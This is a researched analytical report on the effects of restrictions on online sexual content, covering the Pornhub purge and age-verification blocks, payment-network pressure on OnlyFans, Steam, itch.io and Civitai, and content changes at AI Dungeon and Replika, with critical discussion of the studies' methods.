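Economists have measured what Pornhub's viewers did after two restrictions, though nobody appears to have tracked Instagram's users after its 2019 self-harm ban. In December 2020, Pornhub took down about four-fifths of its videos. From 2023, it blocked visitors from most US states that required age checks. Its largest rivals stayed open both times, so researchers could estimate how much viewing moved elsewhere and, in the second case, how much stopped.

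### The purge of December 2020

Pornhub let anyone upload videos, which most people watched for free. In early December 2020, the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof published an investigation alleging that the site carried videos of rape and child sexual abuse. On December 8, Pornhub banned uploads from unverified users. Two days later, Mastercard blocked its cards on the site, saying its own investigation had confirmed unlawful content, and Visa suspended its cards before finishing its inquiry. According to Fortune's *Visa, Mastercard won’t allow charges for services on Pornhub* (2020), a campaign group had asked both companies earlier that year to cut off Pornhub, but they did so only after the article appeared.

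The following week, Pornhub also removed the videos that unverified users had already posted, as BBC's *Pornhub removes all user-uploaded videos amid legality row* describes. The order of events suggests that the article was enough to change the rule for new uploads, while losing the card networks prompted the much costlier step of removing old ones.

Pornhub had 13.8 million videos on December 9 and 2.9 million on December 16. By the following June it had 3.3 million, so even if all the added videos were restored ones, only about 4 percent of the lost videos had come back.

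Pornhub had selected the videos for removal by who uploaded them, without checking their content. The US Federal Trade Commission and the state of Utah later alleged that Pornhub's operators had done little to block tens of thousands of videos and photos of child sexual abuse or nonconsensual sex. Even 99,000 items would be less than 1 percent of the 10.9 million videos that disappeared. The true share of abusive material could be higher, because the allegation covers only what investigators knew about, but the purge almost certainly removed a lot of lawful material too.

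### Rivals gained slowly, and some were less regulated

Madio, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Content Moderation in Search Markets*, estimated the purge's effect on traffic by comparing daily visits to 48 adult sites in eight countries with visits to about 300 news, social media and entertainment sites. They made this comparison to avoid mistaking a general change in browsing over the winter for an effect of the purge. Sites belonging to MindGeek, Pornhub's owner (now called Aylo), lost 41 percent of their traffic within a month.

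Competitors gained more gradually, by just over 1 percent a week. Over six months, visits rose 10 percent at mainstream rivals and 55 percent at "fringe" sites, which are small, often malicious and mostly carry pirated videos. More of these visits came through search engines and link aggregators, which suggests people were looking for the kind of material Pornhub had removed. Pornhub also filed more copyright complaints to remove competing pages from search results.

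The 55 percent figure reflects growth from a small base, and mainstream rivals gained more visits than the fringe sites did. In slides from January 2025, Madio and colleagues estimated that fringe sites gained 6 to 7 million visits a day and mainstream rivals gained 27 to 43 million. By those estimates, the fringe received between an eighth and a fifth of the new visits.

However, the slides and the percentages don't fit together well. If a 10 percent rise added 27 million daily visits, the mainstream rivals would have started with 270 million, about four times MindGeek's traffic. The combined gains also exceed the 25 to 28 million daily visits that MindGeek lost. Some of the new visits must therefore have come from other people, or from former Pornhub viewers who visited several sites looking for what they wanted. The study is good evidence that much of the traffic moved and that some of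 it went to worse sites, but weaker evidence of the exact split.

### Age checks, and a block on whole states

Louisiana's age-verification law took effect on January 1, 2023. It requires websites where more than a third of the material is harmful to minors to confirm that visitors are adults, using a digital ID or a commercial age-checking service. Other states copied it. The Supreme Court upheld Texas's version in June 2025, and 27 states had such laws by November 2026, according to State of Surveillance's *Age Verification and Pornography Laws by State (2026)* (2026).

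Pornhub responded in most of these states by blocking everyone, including adults. It did not block Louisiana, where it uses an outside verification service, or Ohio, whose law it says does not apply to it. *Missouri's age verification law for porn sites is now in effect* (Kellogg, 2026) reports that Pornhub left Missouri when the attorney general's rules took effect in late 2025, months before the legislature's own law did.

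Pornhub's two largest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, belong to a Czech company and ignored the laws. In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) suspect that Pornhub complied because it was the best-known site and wanted to avoid another scandal like the one in 2020.

A state law thus led to a Pornhub ban for every adult in the state, even though it allowed adults to watch after showing ID. Counting only what the law forbids misses most of the lawful viewing it interrupted.

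### How Brown, Davis and Pope measured the effect

The three economists used data from Comscore, which offers people rewards, such as free programs, for installing tracking software. The panel covers about 550,000 computers and phones registered to adults, from January 2022 to December 2024, with people joining and leaving during that period. The data show which sites each device visited and the minutes spent on them.

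The data also record where the device's owner lives. This matters because many people got around Pornhub's block with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through a computer somewhere else. If a Texan connects through Illinois, Pornhub registers a visitor from Illinois, but Comscore still records a Texan.

Brown and colleagues could not simply compare viewing before and after each block, because it might have changed anyway. They used a difference-in-differences comparison, which subtracts the change in places without a block from the change in places with one:

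effect = (after − before, in blocked states) − (after − before, in other states).

Suppose weekly viewing falls from 6.3 minutes to 5.6 in the blocked states and from 6.3 to 6.1 in the others. The estimated effect is a fall of 0.5 minutes, which is the 0.7-minute fall in the blocked states minus the 0.2-minute fall in the others.

This comparison works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without the block. Nobody can observe that directly, so the researchers looked at the 16 weeks before each block and found that the groups had followed similar trends.

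Fifteen states entered the study at different times between January 2023 and November 2024. Brown and colleagues studied each one over its own 25-week window and compared it only with states that had no block during those weeks. The staggered dates make coincidence a less likely explanation, because an unrelated event would have had to reach the states at the same times as the blocks.

### What happened to 100 hours

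Before the restrictions, the average device in the affected states spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 most-used adult sites. That is very little, mainly because two-thirds of devices in the panel never visited an adult site at all. Brown and colleagues divided the time according to what happened to it in the second month after the block:

| What happened to the time | Minutes per device per week | Out of every 100 hours |
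|---|---|---|
| It was already on sites that never complied | 2.29 | about 50 |
| It stayed on restricted sites, probably through VPNs | 1.41 | about 30 |
| It moved to noncompliant sites | 0.49 | about 10 |
| It left adult sites | 0.49 | about 10 |

So total viewing on these sites fell by about 10 percent. But half of the original viewing was on sites that ignored the laws, so the laws could hardly have reduced it. The 10 hours that stopped, which exclude viewing that moved to rivals, are about 20 percent of the 50 hours that had been on restricted sites.

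The same results can support several other headlines, depending on what goes in the denominator:

| Viewing time measured | Fall |
|---|---|
| On Pornhub alone | 54% |
| On all restricted sites in the top 25 | 41% |
| Restricted sites' former viewing, after counting moves to rivals | 21% |
| On the top 25 sites | 10% |
| On all adult sites in the data | 8% |

A company that looked only at its own traffic would see the first figure and might conclude that its ban had halved viewing.

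Viewers who left adult sites may still have watched pornography on Reddit, X or OnlyFans, which Comscore does not classify as adult sites. Time on Reddit and TikTok appeared to rise after the blocks, but the estimates were imprecise. The changes on TikTok, Reddit and X together came to less than half of the missing time.

### How much of it was really VPN use?

The 30 hours are the least certain part of the breakdown. Comscore does not record VPN use, so Brown and colleagues inferred it from the time people in affected states still spent on restricted sites. They acknowledge that people could have spent a little of that time looking at Pornhub's notice about the block. Some of the time was also lawful viewing in Louisiana, where adults could verify their age, though Louisiana is a small part of the total.

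A larger doubt concerns the restricted sites other than Pornhub. By the paper's figures, Pornhub accounts for about 0.64 of the 1.41 minutes attributed to VPNs. The other 0.77 minutes were on sites where viewing fell by 22 percent, compared with 54 percent on Pornhub. Users of those sites may have been more willing to use VPNs, but the smaller fall could also come from how the researchers classified sites. They did so partly by checking in May 2026 whether each site restricted access, 17 months after the browsing data end. If some of the sites began to comply only in 2025, their viewers in 2024 did not need a VPN. The true VPN share could then be closer to 15 hours than 30, and the noncompliant share correspondingly larger, though the 10 percent fall in total viewing would not change.

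VPNs get around Pornhub's blocks because the blocks depend on location. They could not restore the videos Pornhub removed in 2020, and they don't help someone whose chatbot has been trained to refuse erotica. Age checks tied to an account, such as OpenAI's age prediction, are also harder to avoid with a VPN. The viewing that left the restricted sites, about half of which went to competitors, is therefore the more useful comparison for AI. It is still a rough guide, because the most determined viewers probably stayed by using VPNs, and more of them might have switched without that option.

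### What the panel could not see

Many people watch pornography in private browsing modes such as Chrome's Incognito, which Comscore does not record. Private browsing does not get around a state block, so it would distort the results only if people's use of it changed after the law. Brown and colleagues found no increase in use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that advertises its privacy, and took this as a sign that privacy habits had not changed much. People who always browse privately may still respond differently from those in the panel.

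Computers make up 87 percent of the study's devices, while Pornhub reports that about 92 percent of its US visits come from mobile devices. The study also followed each state for only eight weeks after its block. That is long enough to rule out a few days of confusion, but the slow movement after the 2020 purge suggests that viewers might find new sites or lose interest over a longer period.

### What search data can and cannot add

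Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, studied the same laws through Google searches. They compared each state that had a law with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of states without one whose earlier searches had followed a similar path. Three months after the laws passed, searches for Pornhub were 51 percent lower than in the comparison, searches for its main noncompliant rival were 48.1 percent higher, and searches for VPNs were 23.6 percent higher. The results held across many different modeling choices.

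The two studies agree well on direction. Brown and colleagues found a 54 percent fall in time on Pornhub and a rise of about a third on XVideos. Lang and colleagues' percentages are changes from each site's own starting number of searches, not shares of viewers. If Pornhub starts with 100 searches and loses 51, a 48 percent rise for a rival that starts with 80 adds 38 searches, which could account for most of the loss. For a rival that starts with 20, the same rise adds only about 10.

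The data come from Google Trends, which publishes an index of search interest rather than a count of searches. The index doesn't measure how long people watched. Someone might search for a VPN once and then use it every day for a year, while a regular viewer might go straight to a site without searching. Google also locates people by their internet connection, so if a Texan turns on a VPN and then searches for Pornhub, the search can disappear from Texas's figures, as if that person had given up.

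### After a deepfake site closed

MrDeepfakes was one of the best-known sites for deepfake pornography, sexual images or videos that use AI to depict real people without their consent. It opened about a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum, and closed on May 5, 2025. Its operators said a critical service provider had cut it off. A week before the closure, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which made it a crime to publish such images.

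Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, counted posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. They predicted what would have happened in each site's deepfake section from the activity in its other pornography sections, again using a synthetic control. Compared with that prediction:

- a large forum, which they call Website A, had about 737 more deepfake posts a week and 111 more newly active contributors;
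- Website B had about 103 more posts a week in its "AI-generated" category, but no significant change under "Fakes" or "Celebrities";
- the request board on the anonymous forum 4chan had about 3,294 more posts a week.

In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, 86 percent requested a deepfake. Most seemed to be about private people, such as classmates, coworkers and girlfriends.

These numbers are strong evidence that the closure and the new law did not reduce deepfake activity on the three sites, but weaker evidence that MrDeepfakes' users moved there. On Website A, the increase began in mid-March, before either event and around the time of a UK online safety deadline. 4chan was offline for 11 days in April, and with so few comparison boards, a result this extreme would occur by chance one time in ten. AI image tools were also improving throughout the period, which could have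 increased deepfake posts without affecting the ordinary pornography used for comparison. Images in Website B's "AI-generated" category may not show real people.

The researchers found no sign that the three sites were taking deepfakes down, so the study provides little evidence about what vigorous enforcement would do. It does show that one site's closure is a poor measure, because anyone counting posts only on MrDeepfakes would have recorded a fall of 100 percent.

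### The case that the laws had a real effect

Supporters of age verification can reasonably object to calling a 10 percent fall a failure. Adults watched less pornography even though the laws were not meant to stop them from watching it. The result is unlikely to be noise, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall across all adult sites runs from about 5 to 11 percent. Brown and colleagues also cite a separate study of website traffic, by Agarwal and others, which found that some traffic moved to noncompliant sites and that total traffic fell.

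Viewing might also have fallen further, by as much as 41 percent, if all of the top 25 sites had restricted access and their viewers had behaved like those on the sites that did. That estimate assumes that nobody found another site outside the 25. Georgia Tech researchers found age-checking services on more than 1,500 websites in both Georgia and Texas but judged compliance among adult sites to be low.

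In a 2026 letter to Louisiana officials, Pornhub said that 24 of the 30 top results for "free porn" on three search engines led to sites without age checks. It wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to verify age once on each phone or computer, which would also spare Pornhub from having to do it. Mckendry (2026) reports in *Murrill* that the state's attorney general, Liz Murrill, refused to reconsider the law. A check on the device could stop people from using VPNs to avoid it, but Brown and colleagues note that it would not keep them away from sites that ignore the system.

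Utah tried to stop people from using VPNs to avoid its age checks by making sites liable for users who hid their location. A federal judge paused that provision in September 2026 because it held Pornhub's owner strictly liable for knowing where its users were. KSL's *Judge temporarily blocks Utah's new age verification law in Pornhub lawsuit* reports that the bill's sponsor agreed lawmakers might have gone too far.

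Nobody has measured the laws' effect on children, which is the strongest reason not to dismiss them. Comscore's panel has no devices registered to minors, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Adults aged 18 to 24 reduced their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, and teenagers may behave like the younger group. But on home computers, viewing fell more in households with children than in those without, perhaps because some of the viewers were children who didn't know how to get around a block.

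Total minutes may also be the wrong measure for them. Among devices that visited adult sites, the heaviest third averaged 37 minutes a week and the lightest third about eight seconds, so the totals mostly reflect heavy users. A law that kept many children from stumbling on pornography for the first time would barely change the total, even if it achieved much of what its supporters wanted.

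## OnlyFans, Steam and itch.io: bans driven by banks and card networks

Mastercard and Visa publicly cut off Pornhub in December 2020. Payment companies usually influence content rules less visibly, through contracts with businesses that most users never deal with. OnlyFans, a site where creators sell photos and videos to subscribers, blamed its banks when it announced a ban on explicit content in 2021. In 2025, the game stores Steam and itch.io blamed payment companies when they removed or hid adult games.

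### From a card network's rule to a website's ban

When someone buys a game with a Mastercard, the store usually doesn't deal directly with Mastercard. A payment processor such as Stripe handles the purchase for the store. The processor works with an acquiring bank, which accepts card payments on behalf of merchants and has to follow Mastercard's rules. Mastercard can penalize the bank, the bank can pressure the processor, and the processor can drop the store.

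Each of these companies has to guess what the rules forbid. PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down* quotes Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7, which forbids transactions that are illegal or that, in Mastercard's sole judgment, "may damage the goodwill of the Corporation". The rule covers material that is "patently offensive and lacks serious artistic value", such as images of nonconsensual sex. Banks that fail to act on complaints face significant penalties.

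A bank can't know in advance which game Mastercard would object to, so avoiding all adult games is safer. Suppose a store sells $1 million of games a month, 5 percent of them adult, and its processor keeps 3 percent of each sale. The processor earns $1,500 a month from the adult games. If a complaint could cost it $100,000, it has a financial reason to drop them once the chance of a complaint exceeds 1.5 percent a month. The store has even more reason to comply, because it could lose card payments for every game, so it may remove adult games without anyone ordering it to remove a particular title.

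### Mastercard's 2021 requirements

Four months after it left Pornhub, Mastercard announced stricter requirements for sites that sell adult content. Verdeschi (2021), in *Protecting our network, protecting you*, wrote for the company that banks would have to certify that these sites could monitor, block and take down illegal material. The sites would have to:

- document the age and identity of everyone shown and everyone who uploads;
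- review content before publishing it;
- resolve complaints about illegal or nonconsensual content within seven business days;
- let anyone shown in the content appeal for its removal.

Mastercard's rules took effect on October 15, 2021. Their requirement that sites review content before publication was a large change for any site with amateur uploads. The Age Verification Providers Association's *Mastercard Specialty Merchant Requirements drive Age Verification* notes that the rules also applied to dating sites and social media that accept adult uploads, and describes Mastercard as at least as powerful as almost any national government.

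The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about Mastercard's rules. The ACLU's *How Mastercard's New Policy Violates Sex Workers' Rights* objects to the review before publication, the record-keeping and a ban on certain search terms. It argues that such rules can close adult sites, cost sex workers their income and push the industry further out of sight. Mastercard told 404 Media, a technology news site, that the standards focused on confirming age and consent and that it had consulted specialists in preventing child exploitation. It called the allegation of bias against adult creators "demonstrably untrue".

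### OnlyFans reverses itself in six days

On August 19, 2021, OnlyFans said it would ban sexually explicit content from October 1. Behr's *OnlyFans Suspends Ban After CEO Blames Pressure From Banks* reports that the ban would have covered any depiction or promotion of real or simulated sex, and even references to it. Creators could still have posted nudity, but not graphic pictures of genitals.

OnlyFans's chief executive, Tim Stokely, blamed banks for the ban, although its starting date was two weeks before Mastercard's requirements took effect. He told the Financial Times that Metro Bank had closed the company's account in 2019 and that JPMorgan Chase was aggressive in closing sex workers' accounts. According to NBC Los Angeles, he also said that BNY Mellon had "flagged and rejected" every wire transfer linked to OnlyFans. All three banks declined to comment.

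These complaints concerned payments to creators. Stokely said OnlyFans was paying more than a million creators over $300 million a month, according to City A.M.'s *OnlyFans founder blames banks for ban on sexually explicit content*. Even if every subscriber could still pay by card, the business would fail if banks refused to pass the money on to creators.

Sex workers said they would leave and predicted that the site would close without them. On August 25, the day after the Financial Times published Stokely's interview, OnlyFans suspended the ban. The company said its banking partners had assured it that it could "support all genres of creators", but it declined to answer further questions (Arbel, 2021, *OnlyFans reverses explicit content ban after outcry*). Outsiders can't tell which banks gave the assurances or whether the publicity prompted them.

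If those assurances were as OnlyFans described them, they removed the stated reason for the ban. The company also had a strong commercial motive to seek them, because it had built its growth on adult performers. By contrast, adult material was a minority of what Tumblr hosted, and Tumblr kept its ban on nudity for almost four years. OnlyFans could also reverse its ban with just an announcement, because it hadn't yet deleted any videos under the new rule or trained a classifier to find them.

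Banks may not have been the only reason for the original plan. Fortune (2021) reported that OnlyFans had reportedly told investors in June about plans to grow without nudity or sexual content, and that it announced a nudity-free version of the service two days before the ban. Creators therefore had reason to distrust the word "suspended".

Some creators had already moved to a rival, Fansly, but they still depended on payment companies there. Fansly later restricted several kinds of content, according to 404 Media's *Massive Creator Platform Fansly Bans Furries*. Fansly said payment processors classified some pictures of humanlike animal characters as simulated bestiality. Most people in the furry fandom, which centers on such characters, condemn bestiality, so a rule against bestiality content had spread to pictures that only resembled it.

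### Steam and itch.io in July 2025

The campaign against adult games began with *No Mercy*, which itch.io hosted briefly before banning it in April 2025. On July 11, the Australian campaign group Collective Shout published an open letter asking six payment companies, including PayPal, Visa and Mastercard, to stop serving platforms that hosted games with themes of rape, incest and child sexual abuse. The groups that co-signed the letter did not respond when 404 Media asked whether they had tried to verify its accusations.

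Four days later Valve, the company that runs Steam, banned "certain kinds of adult content" and removed a number of games, including some about incest. 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* explains that game developers now had to follow the standards of payment processors and financial institutions. Those standards can change without Valve revising its own policy.

Since 2018, Valve had tried to distribute any legal game. It told PC Gamer that it had defended this policy to the payment processors, which rejected it and cited Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7. Mastercard had refused to speak to Valve directly. Steam is the dominant store for PC games, so its defeat weakens the idea that size protects a platform, though size may still have helped Valve keep the removals narrow.

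On July 23, itch.io hid every work marked as adult from its search and browsing pages, more than 20,000 titles by Notebookcheck's count. In *Update on NSFW content* (2025), itch.io said it went further than Steam because it could not trust its users' tags to identify the forbidden themes across more than two million product pages. Valve approves each game before selling it, so it knew roughly what its store contained, whereas anyone can publish on itch.io. Itch.io also said that it was a small company with "limited ability to 'push back'", and that losing PayPal would have prevented it from paying many of its creators.

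Mastercard responded on August 1 in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), saying that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on any game site, and that it allowed "all lawful purchases". The denial is compatible with Valve's account, since processors can cite a Mastercard rule that Mastercard never applied to a particular game. The claim about lawful purchases is harder to reconcile with Rule 5.12.7, which lets Mastercard refuse a lawful purchase that harms its brand.

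Stripe, one of itch.io's two processors, gave another explanation. It said the card networks generally supported adult content from registered sellers, but its banking partners did not. A game developer who wanted to appeal would have struggled to find out which company had made the decision.

### The lawful works that disappeared

Itch.io hid about 1 percent of its pages from search, but these included everything marked as adult, whether or not it involved a forbidden theme. PC Gamer noted that the material Steam and itch.io had removed was legal in the United States, even if some of it was objectionable. People who had already bought a hidden game could still download it, so its creator mainly lost new customers.

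A game's absence from itch.io's search results doesn't show when or why it disappeared. Early coverage listed *Consume Me*, an award-winning independent game, among the affected games, but itch.io's founder, Leaf Corcoran, said it had been missing from search since 2018 for an unrelated reason, according to a correction in PC Gamer's *Itch.io deindexes NSFW games*. Watson, in *Itch.io Restores Free NSFW Content After Last Week's 'Deindex'*, found that *Mouthwashing*, an acclaimed horror game, was still missing at the end of July, possibly because of the purge.

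itch.io restored free adult works to search on July 31, after eight days. Paid works stayed hidden. Wright, in *itch.io reindexes free NSFW games as Stripe doubles down on moderation*, reports that Stripe would not handle "content designed for sexual gratification", and that itch.io was looking for other processors and would bring paid works back slowly. It gave no date. The partial restoration fits its explanation well, because a free game involves no payment for a processor to refuse.

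itch.io also published a list of prohibited themes to make its older, vaguer rule easier to follow. It admitted that many of the items "can be argued either way". Creators therefore had more warning of what might cause trouble but still couldn't be sure that a particular work was safe.

### When a payment company should refuse

The concerns about age and consent that Meta and Mullenweg raised also apply to payment companies, because these companies profit from each sale of recorded sex. They also face lawsuits. In July 2026, a US federal judge ruled that Visa must answer claims that it profited from child sexual abuse material on Pornhub and related sites (McGrady, *Court*, 2026). In August 2022, a week after an earlier court decision alerted it to advertising revenue that appeared to fund Pornhub indirectly, Mastercard told banks to stop accepting its cards at the advertising business TrafficJunky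 (Mastercard, 2022).

Mastercard's 2021 requirements address those concerns, although they are expensive to follow. They make little sense for fictional characters, who have no identity documents to check. Campaigners against violent games object to what the games depict, and payment companies can reasonably refuse to have their brands attached to it. If a single shop refused to sell a game, customers could go to many others, but nearly all shops rely on the same few card networks. The networks' objections to a lawful game can therefore keep it off the market almost as effectively as a law, with no public debate and no court to hear an appeal.

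US regulators have begun to press payment companies not to cut off customers. In March 2026, the FTC sent letters warning PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard that doing so could break the law if it contradicted the companies' own terms or customers' reasonable expectations. The letters mainly concerned political and religious discrimination. They may do little for adult sites, because a processor whose terms already exclude sexual services can refuse such sites without contradicting those terms or what customers could reasonably expect.

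The refusals have continued. In September 2026 pixivFANBOX, a Japanese site where fans pay artists by subscription, suspended artists over sexual and violent fiction and named payment processors as the cause. *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction* (V, 2026) reports that even years-old posts led to suspensions. *Adult Creators Are Still Losing Bank Accounts* (Mchunu, 2026) describes two performers who lost accounts at large US banks, though one bank denied that the performer's profession was the reason.

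Access to lawful games can also depend on having a credit card. Steam now asks Australians to prove they are adults by linking one, but millions of them don't have one (Plunkett, 2026, *Steam Is Asking Australians To Verify They're Adults*).

### Payment pressure on AI products

Payment companies have changed the rules of AI image sites. In January 2024, Stripe extended its ban on adult services to AI-generated content, 404 Media found. In 2025, Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models, banned depictions of incest, self-harm and several fetishes under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

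Civitai lost card payments despite these concessions. It said in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that its processor had left a day earlier than agreed. That month it also banned models designed to imitate real people, citing new laws as well as payment pressure. In October it turned its non-explicit service into a separate site, where it could accept credit cards again, and kept adult material on the original one.

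Many users had moved to a competitor, Tensor.Art, but in July 2025 it too restricted pornography and models of celebrities, citing "mandatory requirements from credit card organizations" (quoted in 404 Media, 2025). Like Fansly, Tensor.Art depended on the same payment companies as the site those users had left.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 banned models of real people, but users uploaded more than 5,000 of them, about one in ten, to Hugging Face, a large site for sharing AI software, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) warns that others may remain on private computers. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro note that earlier research found cutting off payments to be a weak deterrent to harmful content. Users can't copy and re-upload a closed chatbot such as ChatGPT.

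There is little evidence that banks or card networks have shaped the sexual-content rules of the large chatbot developers. The documented cases involve image-sharing sites where pornography was a major use. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) includes payment processors and app stores in its map of the technologies behind AI-made intimate images of people who did not consent. It also notes that US attorneys general have written to payment processors about the problem. Those letters concern real victims, but Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 would also allow it to object to a chatbot's story about fictional adults.

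## AI Dungeon and Replika: sexual content removed from AI products in use

A company that builds on another company's AI model depends on that supplier much as a store depends on its card processor. In April 2021, the startup Latitude added a content filter to its text game AI Dungeon under pressure from its model supplier, OpenAI. Two years later, the companion app Replika removed erotic roleplay from its chatbot, which about half its users treated as a romantic partner. Both companies partly reversed these changes, Latitude within four months and Replika within seven weeks.

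### A supplier's demand and a rushed filter

In AI Dungeon, a player types what a character does or says, and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude launched the game in December 2019 and moved it to OpenAI's more powerful GPT-3 in July 2020. OpenAI required most GPT-3 customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content but exempted Latitude, according to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021). Erotic stories became popular. A player who found a security flaw analyzed 188,000 adventures from April 2021, and 31 percent contained words that suggested explicit sex.

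OpenAI said a new monitoring system had revealed AI Dungeon players prompting the game to write sexual scenes involving children, and that it told Latitude to act immediately. Latitude says instead, in *OpenAI and Filters*, that it noticed players publishing such stories and raised the matter with OpenAI. Latitude agreed with the ban itself, but says it had to either build a filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which also blocked sex between adults and fantasy violence. It believed the game could otherwise be shut down.

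Latitude began testing its filter in late April without telling players, as it admitted in a statement quoted in Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*. Players complained that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" triggered a warning. TechSpot's *Machine learning text adventure AI Dungeon now censored* describes another flagged line, a question about someone in a "stupid green-jacket".

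Even a low error rate is a serious problem in a game with many turns. If a filter wrongly flags 1 percent of inputs and the errors are independent, a player has a 63 percent chance of at least one wrong flag in a 100-turn story.

Latitude's software also banned some players by mistake, and the company's staff read flagged stories that players had never published. Many players accepted that Latitude should police public stories but considered it an invasion of privacy for staff to read unpublished ones.

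Latitude banned some players for text the model had written, whereas a social media platform can at least assume that account holders chose what to post. Players had noticed since the game's early months that the model sometimes put children into sexual scenes. They later found unsafe material in the data Latitude had used to adapt the model, and Latitude concluded that OpenAI's underlying model contained some too.

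### What Latitude changed

In mid-August 2021, Latitude announced a new arrangement with OpenAI. When an input triggered OpenAI's filter, the game would pass it to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking the player, according to the update quoted by Techdirt. That month, Latitude also stopped staff from reading unpublished stories. It later changed its main supplier and rebuilt the game so that it no longer depended on a single supplier.

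Latitude kept its ban on sexual content involving children and changed only how it enforced the ban. Its later rule, in *What content is not allowed on AI Dungeon?*, forbids content that "promotes or glorifies" the sexual exploitation of children. Latitude enforces the rule with controls that stop the model from writing such content, and does not penalize players.

Latitude's *Playing AI Dungeon* describes one such control. The system generates several replies to each input, so if one fails the filter, the player can receive another. If each of three replies had an independent 10 percent chance of failing, all three would fail only once in 1,000 turns. Replies to the same input resemble one another, so the real benefit is smaller, but the method can hide many false positives from the player. Latitude's *AI Dungeon Community Guidelines* ask creators to set content ratings for published work,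 as AO3 does.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the players who left AI Dungeon, some of whom moved to NovelAI, a rival that launched that June. Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content* reports that the game's Google Play rating fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6, but players can leave a bad rating and keep playing. Wired found many claims on social media of canceled subscriptions.

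Other AI products have since faced similar pressure. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 changes between February 2023 and May 2026 that disrupted people's relationships with AI companions. Janitor AI lost access to a model because of the supplier's terms, and SpicyChat was removed from Apple's App Store.

### Replika's seven weeks without erotic roleplay

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content. The authority gave the company 20 days to meet its requirements or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide revenue. Replika responded by strengthening its age checks and removing erotic roleplay for all users, including adults outside Italy (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika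 AI*, 2024).

Erotic roleplay was a paid feature of Replika, and subscriptions cost $19.99 a month or $299.99 for life. After the update, a companion that had joined in before would answer, "let's change the subject." Replika gave no warning, and users did not know why the change had happened or how long it would last. Some described heartbreak and sudden sexual rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

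On March 24, Replika's parent company, Luka, let people who had joined before February 1 return to their original companions, with erotic roleplay restored. Its chief executive said the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

People who joined later did not get this option. Luka could apply different rules to old and new users because each person talks to Replika privately. This would be much harder on a social network, where old and new users see the same posts.

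Italy's regulator fined Luka €5 million in 2025 for processing users' data without a legal basis and for lacking adequate age checks to keep children out. Neither violation concerned erotica for verified adults.

### What the Reddit posts show

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts that 3,784 users made in January and February 2023 on Reddit forums with "replika" in their names, and divided the posts at February 3. They used software to classify each post as positive, negative or neutral, and a dictionary to find expressions such as "I want to die".

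| Measure | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts with mental health terms | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning refunds | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts rose from about 25 to 38 percent. To check for a seasonal pattern, the researchers looked at the same period in 2022, when the share fell by about 1 percentage point. It also fell by 4 points after Replika released an unrelated feature, "Ask Replika", in June 2023. The June comparison is weaker, because some of the angriest users may have left by then and the rest may still have been recovering from February.

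Two of the researchers read 100 posts that software had classified as sad, because it can misclassify general complaints as sadness. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 connected it to changes in the companion, and 40 described losing the companion. In a separate check of 100 posts related to serious mental health effects, 34 explicitly mentioned struggles and 32 blamed the changes.

This is good evidence that the update upset many people in these forums, but it does not show how many Replika users became ill. Posts quadrupled, so part of the increase in negativity could come from different people posting rather than the same people feeling worse. The 63 posts with mental health terms came from a forum community far smaller than Replika's 2.5 million active users, although some distressed people may have said nothing online.

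The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the removal from the effects of other events that week, when users learned of a regulator's order, received no clear explanation and read one another's angry posts. The data end on February 28, more than three weeks before the restoration, so they cannot show whether getting the old companions back helped.

The rise in refund posts is easier to interpret. Customers had paid for something Luka then removed, so they had reason to ask for their money back even if they felt no attachment to the chatbot.

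### A companion that had become someone else

De Freitas and colleagues think the grief came from "identity discontinuity", the feeling that the original companion no longer existed. Earlier research on people found that a change in someone's morality or personality threatens their perceived identity more than memory loss does. On this account, a Replika that suddenly rejects its user can seem like a different person, even if it keeps its name and face and remembers their conversations.

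They tested the idea with 320 users of AI companion apps, who imagined that an update had either changed nothing or made their companion cold and uninterested in them. Half of each group also read that they could return to the old version. The users then rated how much they would mourn on a 100-point scale:

| Average mourning | Companion unchanged | Companion turned cold |
|---|---|---|
| No option to return | 8 | 51 |
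| Option to return | 16 | 39 |

Because the researchers assigned the scenarios at random, the difference between 8 and 51 shows that imagining a colder companion caused people to expect more mourning. The option to return reduced expected mourning but did not eliminate it. When the companion had not changed, the option slightly increased expected mourning, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden change.

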